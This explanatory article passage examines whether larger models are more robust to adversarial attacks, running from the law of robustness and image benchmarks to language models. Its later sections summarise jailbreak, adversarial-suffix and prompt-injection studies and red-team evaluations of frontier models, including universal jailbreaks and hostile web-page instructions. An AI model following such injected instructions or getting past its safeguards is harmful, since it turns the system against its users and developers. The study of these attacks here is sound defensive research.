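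Bubeck and Sellke compared their prediction with 2017 experiments by Mądry and colleagues, who adversarially trained networks of increasing size on MNIST. Below about 200,000 parameters, robust accuracy was roughly 10%, no better than guessing among ten digits. Near 200,000 it jumped to about 90%, then rose slowly to about 95% at 3 million. The jump came at about a fifth of the lowest predicted size, while the later gains fall inside the predicted range. The old rule of one parameter per example would have predicted 60,000 parameters.

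This agreement is weak evidence for the law. A jump at 200,000 parameters corresponds to an effective dimension of about 3, and a threshold of 3 million parameters corresponds to an effective dimension of 50. The estimate allows a tenfold range of dimensions, so it could have matched many other results about as well.

The estimate also leaves out the law's noise factor, ε/σ. Bubeck and Sellke suggested using the error rate of a reasonably good ordinary model, a couple of percent on MNIST, as the noise level. When 1% of the labels are wrong, the noise factor makes the required size about 25 times smaller than it is for coin-flip labels. That would lower the MNIST estimate to between 36,000 and 360,000 parameters. This range includes both the observed jump and the old rule's 60,000, so the experiment could not be used to distinguish the law from the old rule.

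Mądry and colleagues also measured something different, accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks, while the law relates training error to smoothness in the ℓ2 norm. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a version of the law holds for ℓ∞, but they did not prove one.

### The estimate for ImageNet

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke started from 14 million images with about 200,000 pixel values each. If every pixel value counted as a dimension, the law would require 2.8 trillion parameters. They assumed the effective dimension was a couple of orders of magnitude lower. A dimension of 2,000, for example, gives 28 billion parameters, and they gave a range of 10^10 to 10^11. By their account, the networks researchers were then training for robustness on ImageNet had 10^8 to 10^9 parameters.

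On Twitter in June 2021, Bubeck predicted that ImageNet models would need at least 100 billion parameters for good robustness guarantees to be possible. That figure is at the top of that range and about the scale of the language model GPT-3. He added that the prediction required one to "squint hard enough", like a physicist.

The predicted model size depends heavily on the dimension used. One of the studies that Bubeck and Sellke cite for MNIST also estimated the effective dimension of ImageNet, at about 40. With 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, which is within the range that Bubeck and Sellke said was already in use. If 40 is correct, a shortage of parameters would not explain why those models lacked robustness.

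Bubeck and Sellke doubted that such estimates suit their purpose, because the effective dimension could be higher. If the images of one kind fill only a small region, a smooth function varies less across it, just as it would in a higher dimension. A sphere with half the radius behaves as though it had four times the dimension. For 40 dimensions to act like 2,000, the radius would have to shrink to about a seventh, and nobody has measured whether it does.

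The number of images is also uncertain. The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million, but most robustness research uses ImageNet-1K, a subset with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. Some recent models train on DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. The table multiplies each of these image counts by several possible dimensions, without a noise factor.

| Effective dimension | 1.28 million images | 14 million images | 1.3 billion images |
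|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 51 million | 560 million | 52 billion |
| 2,000 | 2.6 billion | 28 billion | 2.6 trillion |
| 7,000 | 9 billion | 98 billion | 9.1 trillion |
| 200,000 (every pixel value) | 256 billion | 2.8 trillion | 260 trillion |

Bubeck's estimate of 100 billion parameters corresponds to an effective dimension of about 7,000 and the full ImageNet collection. With the same dimension, the estimate for ImageNet-1K is only 9 billion.

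### How small the standard attacks are

The estimate assumes that a robust model needs a Lipschitz constant near 1, on a scale where a typical image has length 1. With a score of 1, such a model would withstand changes almost as large as the image itself. That standard is reasonable for MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by 0.3 of its range, which is about how much MNIST pixels typically differ from their average.

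On ImageNet, the standard perturbation budget is 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or 1.6% of the range. Suppose that pixel values typically differ from their average by a quarter of the range. The largest allowed change is then about 6% of the image's length, and a classifier with a score of 1 can withstand it even with a Lipschitz constant of about 16. Under the law, the required number of parameters is inversely proportional to the square of that constant, so the requirement for 14 million images and a dimension of 2,000 drops by a factor of about 250, from 28 billion to 110 million.

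Like the original estimate, this calculation ignores constants and logarithms, and tightly clustered images would raise the result again. But it suggests that the larger networks of 2021 may already have had enough parameters for the benchmark's small budget. If so, the law does not explain why attacks on them succeeded so often.

### What would count against the estimate

Because the law gives only a minimum size, a robust model well below the estimated size would contradict the estimate, but a large, fragile model would not. Even the robust model would not contradict the theorem itself unless it had also fitted its training labels below the noise level.

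The outcome also depends on how robustness is defined. Bubeck wrote about guaranteed robustness, whereas the usual benchmarks measure how often a fixed set of attacks fails.

### The record on ImageNet

The standard ImageNet robustness test uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on 5,000 images with a budget of 4/255. An early copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, kept by the software index Ecosyste.ms, ranks a 2020 network, WideResNet-50-2, first, with a robust accuracy of 38.14%. In the copy on the Python package archive PyPI, the best result in May 2026 was 59.68%, for the image transformer Swin-L.

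Some models outside that list have scored higher. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained ViT-g/14, a vision transformer with 1.013 billion parameters. By their count, the largest earlier adversarially trained models had about 200 million. ViT-g/14 correctly classifies 71.0% of the test images under AutoAttack and 83.9% of unaltered images. The best earlier model in their comparison, a Swin-L with 197 million parameters, reached 59.6% under attack.

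Adversarial training at this scale would normally take too much computation, because the algorithm has to attack every image before learning from it. Wang and colleagues avoided most of that computation by splitting the training into stages. The model first saw 5.12 billion samples at a reduced size of 84 by 84 pixels, with a weak attack of one or two steps. It then trained briefly on larger images with a three-step attack. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

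Most of the training pictures came from the web and had captions instead of class labels. Wang and colleagues used an existing text model to turn each caption into a list of numbers, and trained the image model to produce a matching list even when an attacker had altered the picture.

ViT-g/14, which was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, also classified 70.4% of images correctly under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2. This test is closer to the law's setting, which uses the ℓ2 norm. But a change of length 2 is at most about 2% of the length of a typical image of this size, so a model can resist it without being very smooth.

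The gain since then has been small. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* by using more computer-generated images and larger models. They also found that the training loss could oscillate, which led to overfitting, and they proposed ways to limit this.

A robust accuracy of 71% at 1 billion parameters is evidence against the strictest reading of the prediction, that useful robustness on ImageNet is impossible below 10 billion. It does not rule out the prediction if useful robustness means resisting nearly every attack. An attacker within the budget can still change the answer on about one in eight images, and the model misclassifies a further 16% without any attack.

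### Did size or data produce the gains?

Robust accuracy varies considerably even among models of similar size. Wang and colleagues list several earlier networks with 87 to 104 million parameters, all trained on ImageNet-1K, whose robust accuracies range from 48.9% to 56.3%. The largest of these networks has the lowest robust accuracy. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein found one reason for such differences. Small changes to the training scheme and to the first layers of a network, which cut the image into patches, noticeably improved robustness.

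Size does help when the design and the data stay the same. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Swin-B and Swin-L trained on the same number of ImageNet-1K samples. Swin-B, with 88 million parameters, had a robust accuracy of 56.2%, while Swin-L, with 197 million, reached 59.6%. A similar increase in the size of ConvNeXt raised its robust accuracy from 55.8% to 58.5%.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show the effects of model size and data step by step. Each row in this table adds a change to the row above. The accuracies are for a 20-step attack, which is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack.

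| Change | Compute, relative to the start | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start: ViT-B/16 on 1.28 million images | 1 | 53.0% |
| Larger model, ViT-L/16 | 3.4 | 55.0% |
| Add 13 million images, same number of training samples | 3.4 | 56.1% |
| Train about three times as long | 6.8 | 58.3% |
| Larger model, ViT-H/14 | 13 | 60.5% |
| Use 1.3 billion web images and train longer still | 53 | 68.2% |

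The two increases in model size added 4.2 percentage points, and the changes in data and training time added 11. The last step changed both the data and the training time, so its 7.7 points cannot be divided between them. The gain from the second increase in model size may also be larger than it looks, because Wang and colleagues shrank the training images further at the same step.

When Wang and colleagues trained ViT-H/14 on the original 1.28 million images, it reached 54.8%, slightly less than the smaller ViT-L/16, and took more than three times the compute. On the larger data set, it was ahead by 2.2 points. They concluded that larger models need larger training sets to realise their potential. Under the law, robustness on a fixed data set requires extra parameters, but in this case adding them brought no improvement.

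A comparison near the top of the range is similar. With the same data and training schedule, ViT-H/14 reached 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and ViT-g/14, with 1.6 times the parameters and compute, reached 71.0%, a gain of 1.2 points. The parameter ratio uses the usual figure of about 630 million for ViT-H/14. Wang and colleagues list 304 million, but that is the usual size of ViT-L, and the compute they report fits the larger figure.

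*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and found that robustness grew with the logarithm of both data and model size. Its tests included random noise, masked regions and changes of style. These are easier to withstand than the most harmful change an attacker can find, so the result is little evidence for or against the law.

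### Scaling on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 images are small enough that researchers can train hundreds of models and vary one factor at a time. In April 2026 the best result on RobustBench was still the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024. Amini and colleagues added an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' network to make MeanSparse, the strongest model in Bunzel's comparison at 75.28%. That figure held only under AutoAttack, and an attack designed to account for the added operation lowered it to 73.10%.

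The leaderboard shows that robust accuracy can rise substantially without extra parameters. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues, a WideResNet-34-10, scores 44.04% under AutoAttack. A WideResNet-28-10, a shallower and therefore smaller version of the same design, reached 67.73% with a newer training loss and 20 million synthetic images. The larger network was evidently big enough for a more robust solution than its training had found.

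Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the model also saw 1 million synthetic images. They then fitted a curve to the best robust accuracy at each level of compute:

accuracy = 50.86 × compute^0.01

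According to this curve, ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.02, so a model at 60% would reach 61.4%. The fit is fairly loose, and the best of the 320 models reached only 60.14%. Their reproduction of one published recipe scored more than three points below the original, although they had checked their implementation carefully. The curve may therefore understate what the best methods achieve.

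In the same experiments, synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters best predicted a model's robustness. The loss and weight averaging during training mattered a lot without synthetic data, but when it was used they mattered less and model size mattered more. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' result for ViT-H/14.

Bartoldson and colleagues let the data grow along with the models. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the loss with

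loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training samples, and A, B, E, α and β come from the fit. The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks as the training data grows, and E is what remains when model size and data are both unlimited. Lower image quality raises B and E. With perfect synthetic images, the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, close to the human level that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated on the same task.

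For good synthetic data, the most compute-efficient way to lower the loss is to increase both model size N and the amount of data D in proportion to about the square root of the compute. Earlier record holders had used models that were too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues showed this with a network of 79 million parameters that scored 71.59%, while the previous record holder in their comparison scored 70.69% with 267 million parameters and the same training compute.

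Parameters and data can partly replace each other. The fit predicts that halving the best model size requires only about 10% more compute, if the smaller model trains on more samples. This trade should fail once a model is smaller than the law's minimum, n × d. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images, that minimum is 154 million parameters if every pixel value counts as a dimension. Bartoldson and colleagues tested model sizes on both sides of that number, and the loss fell smoothly. An effective dimension below about 120 would put all of their models above the minimum, so the smooth curve does not refute the law.

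Their scaling formula implies much larger models than n × d does. The record model took about 10^21 operations to train, and they estimate that human-level robustness would take 10^30. If the best model size keeps growing with roughly the square root of compute, that model would have several trillion parameters. This figure is unreliable because it extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude. But it suggests that a CIFAR-10 model could exceed 154 million parameters, as the record model already does, and still be very far from robust.

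### More data also raises the target

Training on more images has improved robustness on both benchmarks, but it also increases n, and therefore the number of parameters the law requires for a smooth fit to noisy labels. The record CIFAR-10 model trained on 300 million different synthetic images. Even if those images varied in only ten directions, n × d would be 3 billion, several times the model's parameter count. By the law, ViT-g/14 is about 50 times too small for its 1.3 billion web images if their effective dimension is 40, and about 2,600 times too small if it is 2,000.

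These models became more robust as their data sets grew, although a naive use of the estimate would predict the opposite. The most likely reason is that they no longer memorise the noise in their labels. In the experiments behind Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, a network trained on almost every synthetic image only once. Their record model trained on 500 million samples, counting repeats, and about one in eight was a real CIFAR-10 image. It therefore trained on each real image about 1,250 times, but on each synthetic image only once or twice. ViT-g/14 trained on each web image about four times on average.

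A network that sees an example so rarely has little chance to memorise a wrong label, so its training error probably stays near or above the noise level, where the law places no limit on its smoothness. Training on a very large data set would therefore avoid the law's limit, much as stopping training early does. The published robust accuracies do not show how closely these models fitted their labels, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

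Robustness does not seem to require memorising real images. A model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained entirely on synthetic images reached 71.7% accuracy on real ones under AutoAttack.

The number of synthetic images may overstate how much new information they contain. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) found that classification improved most on the test images with the closest matches in the synthetic data. Training on the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test set could give about the same robust accuracy as training on all of them. Some of the reported progress may therefore come from the synthetic images' resemblance to the test set. That would weaken the evidence that huge data sets make models robust to attacks on genuinely new images, and would make n harder to interpret.

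### Has anyone tried the predicted size?

Nobody appears to have adversarially trained an ImageNet model with 10 billion parameters or more. ViT-g/14 is a tenth the size of the smallest model in Bubeck and Sellke's range and a hundredth the size Bubeck gave publicly. Wang and colleagues note that researchers had already trained an ordinary vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, so size alone is not the obstacle. Training a model with 28 billion parameters on ViT-g/14's schedule would take roughly 28 times as much compute as ViT-g/14, even with all the shortcuts.

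A useful test would also need to keep the training set fixed. Someone could train models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters on the same 14 million images until each has a training error below the noise level, and then compare their robustness. If the 1-billion-parameter model were already about as smooth and robust as the others, the estimate would be wrong. If robustness improved sharply near 10 billion parameters or more, the estimate would gain its first direct support. If all three models stayed fragile, the question would stay open, because training might have failed to find a smooth fit.

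A much smaller experiment could test the reasoning behind the estimate. If n × d sets the size at which robust accuracy jumps on MNIST, training on 6,000 digits instead of 60,000 should move the jump from about 200,000 parameters to about 20,000. If the jump did not move, the number of training examples would not determine where it occurs. The results that Bubeck and Sellke used do not test this, because they come from networks of different sizes trained on the same 60,000 images.

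## Did larger language models become harder to attack?

Larger language models are not reliably harder to attack than smaller ones. In experiments that varied only the number of parameters, extra size helped on some tasks but made no difference or hurt on others. Adversarial training and longer reasoning had clearer effects. These results do not contradict the law of robustness, because its premises probably fail during pretraining, when a language model learns from an enormous collection of general text.

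Language models are an obvious place to look for the benefits of size. Some now have more than a trillion parameters, over ten times the 100 billion that Bubeck gave for ImageNet. No robustly trained image model has come near 100 billion.

### Do the law's premises hold for text?

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Each prediction is a training example whose input is the text so far and whose label is the token that follows. These labels are very noisy. For example, many tokens could follow "I had lunch with", and the input doesn't determine which one the writer chose.

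The law applies only if the training error is below the noise level, which for a language model is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every next token. Developers usually train a model on most of its text only once or a few times, so the training loss probably stays above that level, as it probably does for image models trained on huge data sets. Text that recurs across the web, such as a software licence, is an exception, because a model may well memorise it word for word.

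The inputs also differ from those in the theorem. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but can only add, remove or replace whole tokens in a text. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, or vector, so one can still measure the size of such a change. Suppose that every vector has length 1 and that the vectors for different tokens are roughly perpendicular. Replacing ten tokens in a 500-token email then moves the email's combined vector by 20% of its length, compared with about 6% for the standard attack on ImageNet. A guarantee based on smoothness would therefore have to cover much larger changes than it does for images. A correct model must also respond sharply to some small changes, since deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

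Bubeck and Sellke note that their proof works for essentially any distance under which the data satisfy isoperimetry. A version of the law that measures distance by the number of changed tokens is therefore conceivable, but nobody has established isoperimetry for text. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that their version of the law for classifiers fits language models better than the original because it does not need a finite Lipschitz constant. It still needs isoperimetry and still concerns models that have memorised part of their training data.

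### The count for one model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, it has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 21 tokens per parameter. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 113 tokens per parameter. Even by the old rule of one parameter per example, both models are too small to fit their pretraining data.

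The law multiplies the number of examples n by the dimension d, but nobody has a reliable value of d for text. The table shows what several values of d would imply for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Assumed dimension | n × d | Multiple of the model's actual size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the old rule) | 33 trillion | 21 |
| 10 (roughly the estimate for MNIST) | 330 trillion | 210 |
| 100 | 3,300 trillion | 2,100 |
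| 7,168 (the numbers that represent one token) | 240,000 trillion | 150,000 |

Even the last row may be too low, because each prediction can depend on up to a million earlier tokens. On the other hand, the law assumes that examples are independent, and tokens from the same document are not. If each document had 1,000 tokens and counted as one example, n would be only 33 billion, and the model would be large enough for any effective dimension up to 48. But each document would still contain about 1,000 noisy labels to memorise.

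Data compression gives a limit on memorisation that does not depend on d. A model's total loss on a text, measured in bits, is the length to which the text could be compressed using that model. The compressed text and the model together can't, on average, take fewer bits than the noise in the text. DeepSeek stores most of its weights in 4 bits each, so the whole model holds roughly 6.4 trillion bits, or 0.2 bits per training token. Its average training loss can therefore be at most about 0.2 bits per token below the noise level. With 16 bits per weight, the limit would be 0.8. Large language models typically finish pretraining with a loss of two or three bits per token, so the model has far too little capacity to memorise all of its text.

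This conflicts with von Berg and colleagues' statement that language models operate "deep in the overparameterized interpolation regime" and have enough capacity to reach a training loss near zero. That is not true of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining. Their theorem does not cover this pretraining either, because the theorem requires the logarithm of the number of available classifiers to be at least n. At 16 bits per weight, that logarithm is about 18 trillion, well below 33 trillion tokens.

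The description is much more accurate for fine-tuning. Here developers train a finished model further on a small data set, for example to classify spam or refuse harmful requests. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned each classifier on 20,000 examples. Their smallest model had 7.6 million parameters, or 380 per example, and their largest Pythia model had 11.6 billion, or 580,000 per example. Models of this size can memorise every label, although three passes through the data at a low learning rate may not be enough to do so.

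The law still gives no clear size at which these classifiers should become robust. If d is an effective dimension of 100, n × d is 2 million, which is smaller than the smallest model. If d counts 5,000 numbers for each token in a 500-token email, n × d is 50 billion, larger than the largest model.

### Varying the size and little else

Howe and colleagues used two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ten Pythia models share a design and the same pretraining data, about 300 billion tokens, which makes them useful for isolating the effect of size. Qwen2.5 is newer and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. The researchers used its models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

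The models performed up to six classification tasks, such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review was positive. Three automated attacks added a short string of tokens to each text. Howe and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of texts classified correctly before the attack that the model got wrong afterward.

On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. Since the largest model classified about 95% of unaltered reviews correctly, its robust accuracy was at least about 76%. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size did not seem to help when the task was to pick the longer of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam.

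Accuracy on unaltered inputs doesn't explain this pattern. In the spam task, even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly. The larger models had almost no room to improve, yet their robustness varied.

Larger models were consistently harder to attack in one further test, in which Qwen2.5 models had to refuse harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think this is because these versions had already received safety training, and larger models learn from it more efficiently. A later study of the same family, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), compared versions with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It found that larger models took more resources to attack, but their robustness did not increase by as much. The benefit of size also varied with the kind of attack.

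An attacker has to run the model many times, and each run of a larger model takes more computation, so attacking a larger model would take more computation even if it were no more robust. Howe and colleagues found that attacks on larger Pythia models also took more attempts, whereas attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

### What adversarial training adds

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked texts. Each round added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and the model trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

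This protection took little computation compared with pretraining. Before adversarial training, an attack that used a millionth of the pretraining computation succeeded half the time against a Pythia spam classifier. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more in total. They kept any advantage they had at the start but did not extend it. They were better at resisting a slightly different attack from the one in training, in which the attacker inserted the extra tokens a little before the end of the text. No model reliably resisted the attack when the tokens came at the beginning.

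At every model size, the attacker still had an advantage as both sides used more computation. When the defender doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker could hold the success rate at 2% by less than doubling its own. If the attacker needed 50% more each time, for example, ten doublings would multiply the defender's computation by about 1,000 and the attacker's by only about 58. However, this attacker must repeat its computation for each new text, while the developer trains the model only once.

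The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, a large enough model with adversarial training could take more compute to attack than to defend. This assumes that the trend holds beyond 12 billion parameters and that attackers don't find more efficient methods. The trend is still the best evidence that size could eventually favour the defender, but the benefit appears only with adversarial training.

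### More reasoning with the same parameters

Developers can also give a model more inference-time compute by letting it compute for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models that reason in text before they answer. The researchers did not adversarially train the models for the tasks in these tests.

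In one group of tests, the model solved an arithmetic problem while an attacker controlled part of the prompt and tried to force a particular response, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. In another, the model looked up facts on a web page that contained hostile instructions. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some, it rose at first, possibly because a model needs a certain amount of reasoning to carry out the attacker's request.

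Longer reasoning helped much less when the rule was ambiguous. For example, a request about plagiarism can be worded so that it is unclear whether an answer gives general information or practical help. Attackers could find such wordings, and more reasoning did not reliably stop them. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but cannot make a vague law clear.

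They contrast these gains with the effect of more pretraining, which without adversarial training has improved robustness little, if at all. They cite a study by Ren and co-authors in which models with more pretraining compute were less robust on jailbreak benchmarks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse.

The law of robustness cannot explain why longer reasoning makes models harder to attack. Longer reasoning adds no parameters, so it doesn't increase a model's capacity to memorise noise smoothly. The improvement must come from how the model uses its existing parameters.

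*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) later reproduced the benefit of longer reasoning in smaller open-weight models, but found that it made models less robust if the attacker had access to the intermediate steps. Hiding the steps does not remove the risk entirely, because an attacker may be able to extract them, and a model that uses outside tools remains exposed.

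*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps most when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training makes attacked inputs more similar to that data, so models that are already robust should gain the most from further reasoning. In the paper's tests on images, less robust models also benefited when the perturbation budget was reduced. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning adds to adversarial training but is a poor substitute for it.

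### How secure are frontier models?

Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are much larger than the classifiers in these experiments, yet attackers can still get past the safeguards of many of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier systems since 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI says it found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, for every system it tested.

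Some systems now take much more effort to attack. The institute compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. Simple, widely available attacks still worked on other recent systems.

General capability predicted these differences poorly. Across the models in a public attack competition, scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into them. Capability is not the same as size, but the competition result gives little reason to expect size alone to protect a model.

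Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) show equally large gaps between developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that in 2025 tests with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model was probably better than other open-weight models at resisting attempts to turn an AI agent against its user, but it was still less resistant than the US models in the comparison. In tests with UK AISI, CAISI found that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

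DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the most direct evidence that 1.6 trillion parameters are not enough to make a model hard to attack. *Security Stress Test*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model refused every harmful request made directly, but low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested.

Some other large models did far better. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models under identical conditions in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to break.

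The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives more recent figures for the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. In November 2026 tests of safeguards against chemical misuse, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, at least one in 50 would succeed about half the time at the lower rate and about 95% of the time at the higher rate. Real attempts are not independent, so these 50-attempt estimates are only rough.

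### Why these results do not isolate size

The developers of most closed models do not publish parameter counts, so outside researchers cannot plot robustness against size. The models also differ in their pretraining data, safety training and length of reasoning, any of which could outweigh the effect of size.

Many evaluations test more than the model itself. CAISI ran the US models with the developers' additional safeguards, including separate classifiers that block some requests, but ran the open-weight models without any. That reflects how people would use them, but a closed model could score better because of a filter outside the model.

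Even a published parameter count can be ambiguous. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. The law of robustness applies to the total, whereas the compute needed to run an attack depends mainly on the number used per token.

A better test would compare models of different sizes from the same developer, with the same data, safety training and attack budget. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash nearly meet these conditions. They share a design and a training procedure and were trained on almost the same number of tokens, but one has nearly six times as many parameters as the other. Evaluators could run both models without additional safeguards and with the same amount of reasoning, then attack them. If the larger model were clearly harder to attack, that would suggest that size helps at this scale, although it would not show that the law of robustness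 was the reason.
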